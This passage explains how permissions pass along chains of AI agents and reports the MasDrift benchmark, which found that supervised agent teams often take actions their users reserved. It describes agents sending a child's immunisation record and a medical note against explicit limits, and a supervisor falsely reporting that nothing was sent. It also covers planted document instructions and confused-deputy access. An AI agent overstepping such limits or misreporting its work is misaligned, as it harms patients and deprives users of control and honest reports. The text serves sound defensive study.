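The "sub" field identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The service can look up both roles and record both names in its log. An exchange can also produce a token with a narrower scope or a shorter lifetime. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

If one agent hands work to another, the new token can list the earlier agent inside the "act" field, but services must ignore earlier agents when they decide on access. For example, if Dana's request passes through a reader agent to a writer agent, the file service checks Dana, the writer and the token's scope, but not the reader's role. If the reader's limits should still apply, whoever issues the new token has to include them in its scope.

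Exchanging a token also doesn't link the new token to the old one. If the company cancels Dana's token halfway through a task, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related failure in which someone stops a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. It recommends that permission changes interrupt agents during long tasks, because checking permissions only at the start is not enough.

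*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record both the user and the program acting for them when a request passes between organisations. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. The token's "sub" field continues to identify Alice as the request moves from her employer to a travel company and then to that company's internal systems, while the "act" field changes when another program takes over. Services would base their decisions on both the user and the current actor. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and it leaves each organisation to decide who may act for whom. A service could therefore receive a correct token identifying Dana and the agent, check only the agent's role and delete the file anyway.

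*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) gives a rule for deciding what each agent in a chain may do. If a request begins with the set of permissions C₀, every later step may use only a subset of it:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

An agent acting for someone else may not use a permission outside C₀, the set of permissions at the start of the chain, even if it has that permission for other work. If C₀ is Dana's four tools, and none of them deletes files, no agent further down the chain can delete a file for her.

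### "Can view" through a chain of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to a company's existing permissions without rewriting them. They use relationship-based access control, in which a system stores facts such as "Bob is a viewer of folder 1" and answers questions by following the links between them. For an object o, their rule for viewing is

can_view(o) = viewers(o) ∪ (in_scope(o) ∩ delegates(o))

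Here viewers(o) is the set of people who may view the object o. The set delegates(o) contains the agents that those people have authorised, directly or through other agents. The set in_scope(o) contains the agents with an active session in the relevant part of the organisation.

In one example, Bob is a viewer of an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can view the folder because it has both Bob's delegation and a session in the engineering department. It loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session. Delegations can also depend on other conditions, cover only some resources, require several people's approval or limit how many times agents may pass them on.

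Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can view an object only if the agent is in scope and at least one person with permission to view the object has authorised it through a valid chain. Their theorem does not guarantee that this person made the current request. Suppose Bob and Dana have both delegated to the same agent, but only Bob may view a folder. If Dana asks the agent to summarise the folder, the system checks the agent, the permission and the folder, but not Dana. The request succeeds because of Bob's delegation, and the agent is again a confused deputy. The company could avoid this by giving each employee's agent a separate identity.

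Separate identities also help contain planted instructions. In another of their examples, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read documents and another permission to change code. A malicious document can influence the reading agent but doesn't give it permission to change code. The planning agent could still be persuaded to pass on the malicious request, but the coding agent would need its own valid chain of authority from Alice to act on it.

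The extra checks are fast enough for ordinary use. In a test with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, although the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents.

### What happens to a user's limits in a team of agents

Agents have to pass on a user's instructions to one another, as well as the user's permissions. A user who has permission to pay a supplier may still tell the agents to prepare the payment and wait. The MasDrift benchmark by Xu and colleagues measures how well different teams of agents keep to such limits when users reserve some actions for later approval.

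Its 600 tasks come from eight areas of office work, including finance, healthcare and customer support. On average, a task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and 11 available tools, including those for the reserved actions.

Xu and colleagues compared nine team structures. One was a single agent that did the whole task. Three were teams of two, four or eight peers that could pass work to one another. Three were hierarchies with one, two or three levels of supervisors above the workers. The last two were the four-peer team and the two-level hierarchy again, but with titles given to the agents.

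The researchers tested five models separately, plus a mixed team in which GPT-5.6 Sol led workers running on the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. They report 90,000 runs, including tests of two defences on the eight multi-agent structures. The true number may be nearer 80,000, because the results for the team that used only Sol fit 200 tasks instead of 600. They count 715 runs in which that team lost the user's limit, an average rate of 44.7% across the eight structures, which implies 200 runs per structure.

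The table shows averages for the five single-model configurations, without defences or titles.

| Team | Tasks with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two, four or eight peers | 0.6% to 0.8% | 85.7% to 87.0% |
| One supervisor, two workers | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels of supervisors, four workers | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels of supervisors, eight workers | 19.8% | 98.6% |

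Including the teams with titles, the average was 0.7% for peers and 11.7% for hierarchies. Hierarchies completed more tasks, but adding the third level raised completion by only half a percentage point and forbidden actions by eight points. The number of workers alone doesn't explain the difference, because eight peers rarely took a forbidden action.

### Why hierarchies overstep

Xu and colleagues attribute this to supervisors losing the limits in a user's request when they restate it. In one run, a clinic employee asked for a child's immunisation record and said a nurse had to review it before anything went to the school. The chief supervisor passed on the restriction, but a supervisor below it sent its two workers an empty message. Both workers sent the record to the school. The chief supervisor then told the employee that the team had sent nothing.

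However, lost limits cannot explain most of the forbidden actions. A language model checked whether each limit reached the workers intact. For Qwen3.7 Plus with three levels of supervisors, this judge found a weakened or missing limit in 1.3% of runs, but agents took a forbidden action in 33.5%. So in at least 32% of runs, agents broke a limit that the judge had classified as intact. The judge missed about one in six lost limits in a comparison with human labels, far too few to explain the gap.

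Larger hierarchies also made more tool calls, which gave them more chances to do something forbidden. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a single agent made about seven calls per task and the three-level team made 90. But the share of calls that were forbidden also rose, from 0.1% for the single agent to 0.8% with one supervisor and 1.2% with three levels. Extra calls explain much of the increase between small and large hierarchies, but not the difference between a single agent and a supervised team.

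The prompts may explain some of the rest. Xu and colleagues told the single agent that it was responsible for staying within the user's request. They told workers to use all relevant tools and not to stop after one partial lookup, and supervisors to call any tool that was still useful before finishing. The supervised agents also had instructions to stay within their assigned work, but more encouragement to keep using tools. The experiment therefore compares setups that differ in instructions as well as structure.

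In hierarchies, agents took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks when all ran on Sol, 9.4% when all ran on Nano, and 24.9% when Sol led Nano workers. Sol often omitted the user's limits when it wrote instructions, but workers running on Sol usually avoided forbidden actions anyway. Nano workers more often did whatever their instructions seemed to require. In one case, Sol asked workers to mark a medical note for a doctor's signature but didn't tell them that sending it was forbidden. Three Nano workers each sent it to another doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system. A company that uses a strong model to direct cheaper ones should therefore test the whole team.

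### Titles without different tools

The two-level team with titles included a chief supervisor, team supervisors and workers for research, execution, quality assurance and compliance. The compliance worker had instructions in its prompt to check the work against the task's restrictions and report any violations. The table shows how often each team took a forbidden action.

| Model | Without titles | With titles |
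|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sol leading Nano workers | 32.0% | 25.3% |

Titles had no consistent effect. Forbidden actions became more common in three configurations, became less common in two and stayed the same in one. Xu and colleagues ran each task once per configuration, so chance may account for some of the differences.

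The workers' titles were only text in the prompts. Xu and colleagues describe no difference in tools between workers with different titles, so the compliance worker could apparently issue a payment as easily as the execution worker. The experiment therefore tests role labels and gives no evidence about roles that software enforces.

### Checking the original request or passing a policy along

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, called Source and Chain. In both, a separate language model first writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions. For each tool, the policy specifies a scope, such as this week's supplier payments, and a stage: now, after approval or never. In the payment task, the agents may draft the batch now and issue the payments only after approval. They may never search the company's policy manual, because the task doesn't require it.

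When an agent makes a call, the defence gives the scope a score of 0 if the call fits it, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if the call falls outside it. The three stages also score 0, 1 and 2. The decision is

decision = max(scope score, stage score)

where 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation and 2 refuses it.

Source keeps the original policy outside the team of agents and checks every call against it, so a limit still applies if the supervisor leaves it out. Chain instead passes the policy along with the work. At each handoff, a model can narrow the policy for the next agent, but ordinary code prevents the model from widening any part of it.

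| Model | Forbidden actions, no defence | With Source | With Chain | Required calls blocked by Source | Required calls blocked by Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
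| Sol leading Nano workers | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.5% | 51.7% |

Chain stopped nearly all forbidden actions, but it also reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 36.3 percentage points, compared with at most 4.5 for Source.

Chain blocked so many required calls because the model that narrows the policy has to guess what later agents will need. It sees the policy it inherited, the next part of the task and the next agent's role, but not the user's original request. If it removes a tool that an agent further down needs, nobody can restore it. Suppose each handoff keeps a needed tool with probability 0.8. After three handoffs, the tool is still available with probability

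0.8³ ≈ 0.51

Chain follows the rule that permissions may only shrink along a chain, but that rule doesn't require them to shrink at every step. Passing on the original policy unchanged would also satisfy the rule and avoid the guesses.

Source looks weaker in the table than it might be in practice, because the researchers automatically approved every request for confirmation. When they replayed the runs with every request refused, forbidden actions occurred in at most 0.1% of tasks. Refusing every request lowered completion by about one point or less for five configurations and by 5.8 points for Sol. Agents might have completed more tasks if the replay had let them try another approach after a refusal. A real user's results would probably fall between these extremes, and closer to automatic approval if the user had stopped reading the prompts.

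Neither defence was attacked in these tests. Planted text should not affect the model that writes the original policy, because that model reads nothing a stranger could have written. But another model helps decide whether a call fits the policy's scope, and it reads the call's arguments, which planted text can influence.

Source also doesn't solve Dana's case by itself, because its policy records what the user requested, not what the user is allowed to do. If Dana clearly asks for the price list to be deleted, the policy will allow the deletion. The host therefore has to check her role as well. It could store her identity and the policy for her request where no agent can change them, then check every call in the task against her permissions, the acting agent's permissions and the policy.
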